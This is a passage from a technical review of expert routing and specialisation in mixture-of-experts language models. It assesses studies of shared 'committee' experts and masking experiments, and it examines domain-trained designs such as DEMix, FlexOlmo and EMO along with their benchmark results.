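The same thing happens in real models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick removed the minor directions from the hidden states of 50,000 tokens and checked whether the model still chose the same experts. The top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but with 1,200 of 2,048 directions left, the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Similar hidden states therefore explain the first choice much better than the later ones.

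### Why a linear router can still have specialists

The larger claim, that specialisation belongs to the hidden states rather than to the router, does not follow from the router's linearity. The bound holds for every linear classifier, including a linear spam filter, which gives similar emails similar scores and still detects spam. If legal text shifts the hidden state in a particular direction, a router row that points in that direction will send legal tokens to its expert, which then has a routing preference for law even though the bound holds. A router needs hidden states to differ between domains in order to separate them, so these differences help explain specialisation by domain and are not evidence against it.

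Training also changes the hidden states that the router receives. The prediction error passes back through each expert layer into the layers before it, so the model can learn hidden states that its router separates well. Ahrac and colleagues showed that a chosen expert's router row and input weights move along the same hidden states, so the experts adapt to this division too.

The router determines which differences between hidden states affect the scores. For example, load balancing tends to make a router ignore what all tokens share. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also fed the models passages with their tokens shuffled or reversed. The routers became less certain, and their rows aligned less closely with the hidden states. A trained router has therefore adapted to the hidden states of ordinary text.

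Their argument is more convincing as a warning about interpretation. Ordinary training doesn't require hidden states to group text by the subjects that people recognise, so working out what an expert does may be as hard as working out what the hidden states represent. They also think a mixture-of-experts model needs some kind of specialisation to use its parameters efficiently. The "myth" in their title is that this specialisation must follow human domains. Their argument concerns where tokens go and leaves open what the experts do with them, which removal experiments test.

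### The same question in different words

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick support the warning with an experiment on 30 competition mathematics problems. They had three mixture-of-experts models read solutions written by 60 AI models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing, and compared these sets by Jaccard similarity. The sets overlapped by about 60% when different AI models had written solutions to the same problem, and by about as much when the same AI model had written solutions to different problems. They overlapped by considerably more when the same AI model had written two solutions to the same problem.

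The paper always compares experts within the same reading model, although its summary describes overlap "between different models". The result shows that an author's writing style affects routing about as much as the question does. This is evidence against experts dedicated to particular mathematical topics, such as geometry, but it cannot be evidence against experts for mathematics as a whole, because every text in the experiment was a mathematics solution.

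The 60% figure is also hard to interpret by itself. If a layer used all its experts equally, 80% of the routing would require 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.67. If half the experts handled 80% of the routing, random sets would score 0.33. An overlap of 60% could therefore be below chance or well above it, depending on how unevenly the model uses its experts.

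### From the prompt to the answer

Routing can also change once a model starts generating an answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave the model Ling-mini pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked for the same concept in plain or mathematical language, and a third asked for solutions in different languages. Expert use was almost identical for the two prompts in each pair. During the answers, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing on the prompts did not predict which. The prompts in each pair may have shared much of their wording, which would help explain why their routing was so similar.

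In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b routed two unrelated texts, a 411-token exam question and a 2,500-token passage about the history of Wimbledon, to nearly the same experts. The routing patterns diverged as the model wrote its answer to the exam question.

The researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, which they chose using a single handwritten paragraph. The prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four topics, but it rose substantially on text that included the answers.

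They suspect this is because gpt-oss begins its answers in a nearly fixed way, so its last layers prepare much the same output after any prompt. Removing the chat formatting from the gpt-oss prompts weakened the effect, and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, an instruction-tuned model without a reasoning stage, showed no comparable effect. Studies that record routing only on prompts can therefore miss differences between domains that appear in the answers.

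### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the top experts of nine MMLU domains in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.87 in all three models, so two domains shared about 7.4 of their top eight experts in OLMoE and Qwen3, and about 5.6 of their top six in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The lowest value was 0.53, in Qwen3.

They then looked for the experts that stay near the top in every domain, which they call a standing committee.

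1. *Rank.* In each domain, they ranked a layer's experts by average routing weight.
2. *Filter.* They kept experts that were in the top *k* in more than 80% of the domains, which means at least eight of the nine.
3. *Select.* For each remaining expert, they calculated its average rank and how much the rank varied between domains. An expert joined the committee if no other candidate was better on one of these measures and at least as good on the other.

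The committee includes only experts that rank high in nearly every domain, so it is independent of domain by definition. The share of routing weight its members receive is more informative. The table summarises the layer-by-layer figures.

| Model | Experts in the committee | Median share of routing weight | Highest share | Layers with more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1–3 | 28% | 44.0% | 0 of 16 |
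| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1–5 | 40% | 67.0% | 5 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1–4 | 42% | 70.5% | 10 of 26 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues say that the committee consistently receives the majority of the routing weight, but it does so in only 15 of the 90 layers. The highest share in their table is 70.5%, for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. That model runs six routed experts per token, so if all six had equal weight, four experts that always ran would receive 67%. Most of the 70.5% may therefore come from the same experts running every time.

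Committee membership also depends on how many experts run per token. When the team reduced OLMoE's setting from eight experts to six, only 39% of the original members remained. With four, 17% remained, and with 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did. A small committee still formed at each setting, but most of its members were different.

There is little doubt that some experts are widely used. Hu and colleagues, using a different method, also describe a small set of generalist experts that are active across tasks. How much of the model's processing these experts do remains uncertain.

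### Reading the router at the last token

These overlaps come from routing at the last token of each question, where shared prompt endings may inflate them. The effect could be large, since Zhou and colleagues found that comparing only shared tokens doubled the overlap of neurons between domains in OLMoE. The last token also comes just before the answer, which is a letter from A to D in every domain.

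Load balancing is another reason to doubt that the committee dominates ordinary text. DeepSeek-V2-Lite was trained with a penalty for uneven loads, and an expert that ran on every token would carry about 11 times an even load. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that load balancing works against the way models naturally organise themselves. A simpler explanation is that the committee's experts run on nearly every final token but much less often elsewhere, which would not conflict with load balancing.

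The team's analysis of individual words fits this reading. In OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly went to committee members, while chemical symbols and financial terms went to many different experts. Experts that follow grammar would produce this pattern, and the same ones would be busy in every subject because common words appear in all of them. The test is lenient, however, because it counted a word if it repeatedly activated a committee expert in as few as three of the nine domains.

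To check whether the committee depends on the exam format, the team also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web passages in ten languages. They again found small committees of one to four experts, which received between 12% and 66% of the routing weight. The passages were up to 512 tokens long and had no common question format, so a fixed prompt ending cannot explain this result, although many passages may have ended with a full stop.

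The committee for web text mostly differed from the one for MMLU. In six of the 14 layers reported, the two committees shared no members, and in seven others they shared only one member and were not identical. They matched only in layer 10, where both consisted of the same single expert. Each kind of text therefore seems to have its own small group of busy experts, which is a weaker claim than one group handling everything. The test grouped passages by language, for example into European and Asian languages, so it did not compare subjects.

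### Masking the committee

An expert that is used often is not necessarily important, so Wang, Xu and colleagues also disabled the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU. They suppressed the committee's routing weights in one layer at a time and rescaled the weights of the remaining experts. Accuracy fell from 0.39 to between 0.03 and 0.19 across the 11 layers they tested, including 0.12, 0.09 and 0.03 in the three layers they highlight. The table shows some of these results alongside the committee's size and routing weight in the same layer.

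| Layer masked | Experts in the committee | Share of routing weight | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 23.6% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 21 | 1 | 22.1% | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| 26 | 2 | 34.6% | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The damage increased with depth, not with the committee's share of the routing weight. Masking one expert with 22% of the weight in layer 21 did slightly more damage than masking four experts with 70% in layer 19. This suggests that the model may be sensitive to any disturbance in its later layers.

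The score for layer 26 is also too low to reflect lost knowledge alone. The model answered 62% of the questions, but only about 5% of those answers were correct, whereas guessing among four options would give about 25%. Many of the responses counted as wrong were therefore probably not sensible choices between the options. A model that could no longer answer in the right format would produce similar results, even if it still knew the subject.

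Masking other busy experts would help to separate these explanations, but the team lists this control as missing. Without it, the test cannot show that the committee matters more than other busy experts. Experts 1 and 9 in layer 3, for example, would have been suitable candidates. They were also active in all nine domains, though with lower average weights, and did not belong to the committee.

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) describes a better-controlled experiment on a model that runs 8 of 128 experts per token. The researchers grouped experts by their routing and recorded each group's expected role before removing any group. They counted an effect only if it was larger than the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen experts.

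The experts that received the most routing weight formed a shared core, but the core was redundant. Routing weight did not predict how much removing a group would hurt, or whether the damage would be confined to one ability. The random experts used for comparison were presumably less busy than the core, which should have made the core look more important, so the finding that it was redundant is more convincing. Most groups that seemed specialised from their routing were also entangled with other abilities. The one clear exception was a group for Arabic, which adds to the evidence that languages have their own experts.

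### Similar experts that do different work

If the same experts run together in every domain, they might perform the same function. A related idea is that each chosen expert should process a separate part of the hidden state, so experts with overlapping inputs would be redundant. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested this idea in six models.

For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best describe the hidden states it receives. They then divided the distance between two experts' directions by the variation among small neighbourhoods of tokens within one expert. A ratio well above 1 would mean that experts handle clearly separate regions. In 18 layers, the ratio was between 0.78 and 1.06, so inputs to different experts differed about as much as inputs to the same expert.

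The experts the router chose fit their tokens better than the alternatives did, even though the experts' regions overlap. When the researchers replaced a token's experts with others that were used about equally often, the replacements left between 1.01 and 1.90 times as much of the hidden state unexplained, with a median of 1.28.

Tian and colleagues next asked whether the experts chosen for a token complement one another. In OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, they took each token's experts in order of router score and measured how much of the still unexplained part of the hidden state each one covered. In all 39 combinations of layer and rank, the chosen expert covered more than the highest-scoring expert the router had left out. But this advantage was always smaller when measured after the experts actually chosen before it than after a different set of experts. This makes sense because the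 router uses the same hidden state to pick every expert, so the chosen experts tend to cover the same directions.

Despite this kind of overlap, adding the next chosen expert improved the prediction of the next token in 24 of the 39 cases, and the other 15 results were inconclusive. The gains shrank quickly. In layer 16 of OLMoE, the second expert lowered the prediction loss by 0.091 and the eighth by only 0.003. But replacing all seven lower-ranked experts in that layer did more damage than replacing the top one.

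*Geometric Asymmetry in MoE Specialization* (Liu, 2026) compared what experts compute as well as what they receive. An expert's Jacobian is a matrix of how much each number in its output changes when each number in its input changes slightly. Liu averaged each expert's Jacobian over a body of text and calculated the cosine similarity between experts. The similarity was between 0.03 and 0.09 in Mixtral and almost exactly 0 in Qwen1.5-MoE, although the experts' inputs partly overlapped in both models.

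These low values show that the experts are not near copies of one another, but they are weak evidence of specialisation. Two large random matrices also have a cosine similarity close to 0, so experts with independent random starting weights would score about 0 before any training. The low values are more informative about Mixtral if its experts began as copies of one dense block, because their similarity would then have started at 1.

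Both studies imply that pruning a model by merging or deleting experts whose inputs look alike may remove computations it needs. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend using similarity only to find candidates, then testing the model's predictions without them while the other experts stay in place.

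## Training experts to follow domains

Ordinary training lets the router divide text by token, grammar or subject, and usually produces a mix of all three. Some designers have instead trained models to divide text by domain, first by using labelled text and later by making the tokens of a document share experts.

### One expert per label

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) uses the simplest rule and routes text by its source. It replaces every feed-forward block in a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of training text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Amazon reviews. All of a document's tokens go to the expert for its source in every layer. The rule needs no learned router or load balancing, because each processor trains on one source and all sources supply the same amount of text.

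The table gives perplexity for a model with 1.3 billion active parameters on six of the sources, with the average over all eight.

| Source | Dense model | Own expert only | Experts mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | 13.5 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 14.0 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Court opinions | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Web pages | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| News articles | 12.5 | 13.3 | 13.1 |
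| Reddit comments | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| Average of eight | 13.8 | 13.8 | 13.4 |

Web pages, news and Reddit comments each cover many subjects, but the expert trained on one collection could not learn from related text in the others. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that fixed domains are "too rigid" and combined the experts when the model is in use, giving each a weight. An expert's weight is proportional to the probability it gave the text so far, multiplied by a prior estimate of how common its domain is. If two domains are equally common and the legal expert gave the text four times as much probability as the medical expert, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

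Mixing helped most on Reddit comments, but it requires running several experts per token. A dense model given a token naming the source also averaged 13.4, so separate experts had no advantage at this size. In the smallest models, with 125 million active parameters, mixed experts were clearly better (17.8 against 19.2).

The experts held most of what the model learned about their sources. In the smallest model, disabling the expert for a source raised perplexity on that source from 18.2 to 28.5 on average, close to the 30.6 of a model that had never trained on it. But the attention layers had trained on every source, so removing an expert does not guarantee that everything learned from its source is gone.

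### Separate experts behind a learned gate

*Branch-Train-MiX* starts with separately trained experts, as Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge does, but ends with an ordinary gate. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of the dense model Llama 2 7B and trained one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then used the feed-forward blocks of the copies and the original as four experts in each layer, and averaged all the other weights. Finally, they trained the combined model on 80 billion tokens from all the sources, with a gate that chose two experts per token.

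The resulting model scored 47.9 on average across mathematics, code, knowledge and reasoning tests, compared with 40.7 for the original model and 44.5 for a dense model trained further on the same text. A mixture that started from four identical copies of the original scored 46.3 when trained on the same text and 47.3 when trained with about the same computation, so starting from domain experts helped only a little.

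The gate did not consistently send inputs to the expert trained on their domain. Without the auxiliary loss, it relied on the mathematics expert for every kind of task and hardly used the code expert. With the loss, it used the code expert most for both code and mathematics. In a shorter training run, adding the loss raised the score on a set of programming problems from 19.5 to 27.4 but lowered the GSM8K score from 34.6 to 29.8. Freezing the experts during the final stage made almost no difference, so the experts kept their abilities, while the gate and the auxiliary loss determined which ones the model used. Sukhbaatar and colleagues say the domain specialisation only partly survived.

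### Experts that data owners can withdraw

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed *FlexOlmo* so that organisations could contribute to a model without handing over their text, and could withdraw later. Each expert belongs to a contributor. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text, and then added the experts as follows.

1. *Pair.* Each owner receives the public model and gives every layer a second expert, which starts as a copy of the public one.
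2. *Train.* The owner trains only the new expert and its router row, on 50 billion tokens of private text. The public expert, its row and the attention layers stay frozen.
3. *Join.* The developers put all the experts into one model and stack their router rows into one matrix. Each layer runs four of eight experts per token.

An owner's router row starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents, and training on the prediction error then adjusts it. Training compares each new row only with the public one, so it never calibrates two owners' rows against each other. The developers compensate by giving each owner's expert a negative offset, and they can also tune the rows briefly on public text that resembles the private text.

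Shi and colleagues simulated seven owners, with collections such as news, mathematics, code and Reddit comments. The joined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier merging method. They report an average relative gain of 41%, although the joined model's average is only 24% higher than the public model's. Much of the improvement came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and code, from 1.1 to 17.2.

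In a smaller test with three owners, the joined model scored lower than an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the text together, 47.8 against 51.5, but the ordinary model needed about twice the computation. When the ordinary model was given equal computation and half the text, it scored 46.3. The method also depended on training each expert beside the frozen public one. Without that step, the average was 38.8, against 46.7 for the full method before tuning.

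The router usually sent text to the matching expert, but it also often used the public expert and chose different combinations in different layers. Removing the news expert lowered scores on news writing and barely changed the other results. Unlike in DEMix, the shared weights had never been trained on the removed expert's collection.

Sharing an expert still reveals something about its training text. When Shi and colleagues prompted the joined model with the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents, it reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on them. *Train separately, merge together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extends separate training to the later stages, in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason.

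All three methods require someone to choose the domains first. This suits FlexOlmo, where ownership sets the boundaries, but works poorly for general web text. *EMO* (2026), a post from Ai2, which also developed FlexOlmo, points out that labels are costly and ambiguous, and that it is unclear which expert should handle a domain nobody planned for. Domains also overlap. The mathematics expert in Branch-Train-MiX, tested alone, scored 25.0 on a programming test, compared with 12.8 for the original model.

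### Routing whole sequences without labels

A router can also send all of a text's tokens to the same expert without a domain label. *Beyond Distillation* (2021), a study of machine translation, describes a router that does this for each sentence by averaging its token representations. The paper compares this method with choosing the expert by target language or language pair.

In the small models tested in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, making every token in a sequence use the same experts raised perplexity. With two of four experts running, routing by sequence gave a perplexity of 10.67 on Wikipedia text in four languages, against 9.91 for routing by token. On English web text, the figures were 24.98 and 22.63. The sequence router did not separate the languages, although languages are about the easiest groups to find. Assigning each language its own expert by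 hand did no better than a learned router that chose once for the whole model (11.72 against 11.61).

*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) supports the idea that routing by task label isolates domain knowledge in separate experts. Its experiments route token by token, and it suggests comparing them with label-free routing of whole sequences.

*Lory* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) routes text in segments of 256 tokens. Its router averages the hidden states of one segment and uses the result to decide how much each expert contributes to the next, so it never uses information from later text. The model combines the weight matrices of all the experts in these proportions, rather than selecting the top few experts, and the merged expert processes the whole segment. Every expert therefore receives a training signal on every segment.

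Training text usually strings together unrelated documents, so one segment may have little to do with the next. Zhong and colleagues therefore placed similar documents next to each other. Their models had up to 32 experts and 29.5 billion total parameters and trained on 150 billion tokens. With 1.5 billion active parameters, the 32-expert model had lower perplexity than a dense model on books (12.3 versus 13.6) and Python code (8.7 versus 10.4). The experts also specialised by domain without labels. But merging requires all the experts at the start, so it does not make a subset usable alone.

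"Sequence-level" routing can also mean dividing a sequence's computation unevenly among its tokens. In *Route Expert by Sequence, Not by Token*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a total number of expert slots for each sequence and let hard tokens use more of them than easy ones. This improved OLMoE's average score from 29.7 to 31.5 after fine-tuning, but it does not encourage the tokens of a document to use the same experts.

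### EMO: a pool of experts for each document

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes a compromise between routing individual tokens and routing whole documents. Each document gets a pool of experts, and the router selects experts for each token from that pool. The only information about domains that training uses is where documents begin and end.

The router first computes the usual softmax probabilities *p<sub>t</sub>* for every token *t* in a document of *T* tokens. It then averages them and puts the *d* experts with the highest averages into the pool *D*:

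$$D = \text{top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

Experts outside the pool get a probability of zero, and the router renormalises the others:

$$\hat{p}_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in D} p_t(j)} \quad \text{for } i \text{ in } D, \qquad 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

Each token then uses the top *k* experts under these new probabilities. The table shows an invented document of four tokens, with five experts, a pool of three and two experts per token.

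| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Choice without pool | Choice with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 4 and 5 | 2 and 3 |
| patient | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| took | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| insulin | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
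| Average | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.13 | – | – |

Experts 1, 2 and 3 have the highest averages and form the pool. For "The", their probabilities sum to 0.30, so dividing each by 0.30 gives 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33, and the token goes to experts 2 and 3. The other tokens keep the same experts, with slightly higher weights.

In an ordinary model, expert 4 could specialise in "the", because the word appears in almost every document. In EMO, expert 4 would have to be in every document's pool to do this, and when the pool is small, one common word rarely raises an expert's average enough to include it. The experts that handle medical words must then learn to handle "the" as well. This probably explains why small groups of experts can work alone, but it may also slightly reduce quality, because several groups learn the same common words.

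### Pool size and balancing

The pool size *d* sets how strong the constraint is. If *d* equals *k*, all tokens in a document use the same experts, and if *d* includes every expert, the model is an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. Wang and colleagues first fixed *d* at 32. That model scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts kept but 33.6 with all 128. They then drew *d* at random for each document, from 8 up to all 127 routed experts, and the new model scored 38.1 with all 128 experts.

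The constraint is fairly mild. When the pool size is drawn uniformly, pools contain 67.5 experts on average, more than half of the total, and only about a fifth of documents get a pool of 32 or fewer.

Balancing the load within each micro-batch works against the pool, and Wang and colleagues found that it made training unstable. Like Qiu and colleagues before them, they balanced the load over many documents instead, so that different documents could use different experts.

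The choice of pool depends on the whole document, including words the model has not yet predicted, so it could leak information about those words during training, as Expert Choice routing does. But the router picks only one pool per document in each layer, which reveals much less than separate choices for every token. The full model does not use pools during testing, so a leak cannot inflate its scores.

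### Scores for the full model

The main model has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and the router picks eight per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion while lowering the learning rate. They also trained an ordinary model with the same architecture on the same text.

| Test | Ordinary model | EMO |
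|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO came close to the ordinary model but scored lower on four of the five tests, though Wang and colleagues describe the two as matching. It also scored lower on the same four in an earlier comparison, after 130 billion tokens, so the loss is probably real. On GSM8K, the loss is about a seventh of the ordinary model's score.

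### Keeping a quarter or an eighth of the experts

The main test was whether a subset of experts could handle a subject alone. For each subject group in MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the team set aside between 103 and 1,427 practice questions, ranked the experts by their average routing probability on them, and deleted all but the highest-ranked in each layer. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 and the ordinary model about 15. The ordinary model started at 42.4 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, so losing 15 points leaves it little better than guessing.

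The table shows EMO's MMLU scores next to those of a model that trained normally for 1 trillion tokens and used document pools only in the last 50 billion.

| Experts kept per layer | EMO | Pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The late start gave some of the benefit, so the grouping does not depend entirely on how routing settles early in training.

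The ordinary model's poor results do not seem to come from a bad choice of experts. The pruning method that Dong and colleagues used on DeepSeek-R1 chose better subsets for the ordinary model, especially at larger sizes, but the model's scores still fell sharply. EMO did about equally well with either method, and a single practice question, with its worked examples, was usually enough to pick the experts. Among the models trained on 130 billion tokens, a 32-expert subset of EMO matched or outperformed a 32-expert model trained from scratch.

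On the exams' "other" category of miscellaneous subjects, the same subsets did worse than small models trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues leave this category out of their averages and take the failure as evidence that each group's abilities are localised. A more direct test would give the law questions to the subset chosen for biology, for example, but the team compared its chosen subsets only with random ones, which quickly fell to the level of guessing. The results therefore show that EMO's experts can be used in isolation, but give only indirect evidence that each subset is specific to its subject.

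In a first attempt at updating one group of experts, the team trained a 32-expert subset further and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the subset used alone.

### What the groups correspond to

To see what the router had learned, Wang and colleagues sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. An AI model, Claude Code, then described each cluster. The ordinary model's clusters included prepositions, proper names, definite articles and forms of "to be", while EMO's included health, news reporting, US politics, and reviews of films and music. In Ai2's example of a health article, nearly all the tokens fall into EMO's health cluster, but in the ordinary model the largest share falls into a cluster for possessives and definite articles.

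EMO also has a cluster for the first token of each document, where the router has no context. By the second token, routing has usually moved to a pattern that lasts for much of the document.

Some of this follows directly from the method, since training pushes the tokens of one document towards the same experts. That does not explain why different documents on health should use the same experts. Better evidence for this comes from a comparison of 20 million web documents in 24 categories assigned by an existing classification. For most pairs of categories, average expert use had a cosine similarity above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO, with the clearest separation in later layers. Related categories also stayed closer together in EMO. Some of the groups, such as news reporting, reflect genre as well as subject.

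The two models shared an architecture and training text, so the difference comes from the pool rule. Document-level pressure can produce groups of experts that follow domains, which ordinary token routing did not do here. Ordinary models do have some of this structure, since Zhou and colleagues found each domain's neurons concentrated in a minority of the experts. But an expert that holds many of a domain's neurons may still depend on others for common words, which would explain why removing those others does so much damage.

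### Whether it would work in a larger model

No larger-scale repeat of EMO appears to have been published by early December 2026. Kimi K3 has 200 times as many total parameters as EMO, and EMO scores far below current models on school mathematics. It is therefore uncertain whether the small loss in quality would shrink or grow in a larger model.

One reason for optimism is that large models can learn to keep using the same set of experts. Shen and Henderson (2026), in *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B change their active experts at 94% to 100% of tokens, whatever the subject. They then added a small controller to each layer of gpt-oss-20b. The controller restricts the router to a set of allowed experts and is penalised in training whenever it changes the set. After light further training, the set changed at fewer than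 5% of tokens, down from over 50%, and the model kept up to 90% of its accuracy. These sets need not match domains, but the result suggests that a trained model can tolerate such restrictions.

The case for EMO's method is weaker where ordinary models still perform well after pruning. DeepSeek-R1 kept almost all its performance with half its experts, chosen by domain, so large models may need document pools less than the ordinary 14-billion-parameter model suggests. EMO's advantage would have to appear when only a quarter or an eighth of the experts are kept, which is also where the memory savings are largest.

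The tests also used exam questions on one subject at a time. A long conversation or programming session can move between code, law and everyday language, and a subset of experts chosen for one of them might fail on the next. EMO's poor results on miscellaneous subjects suggest this could be a serious limitation.
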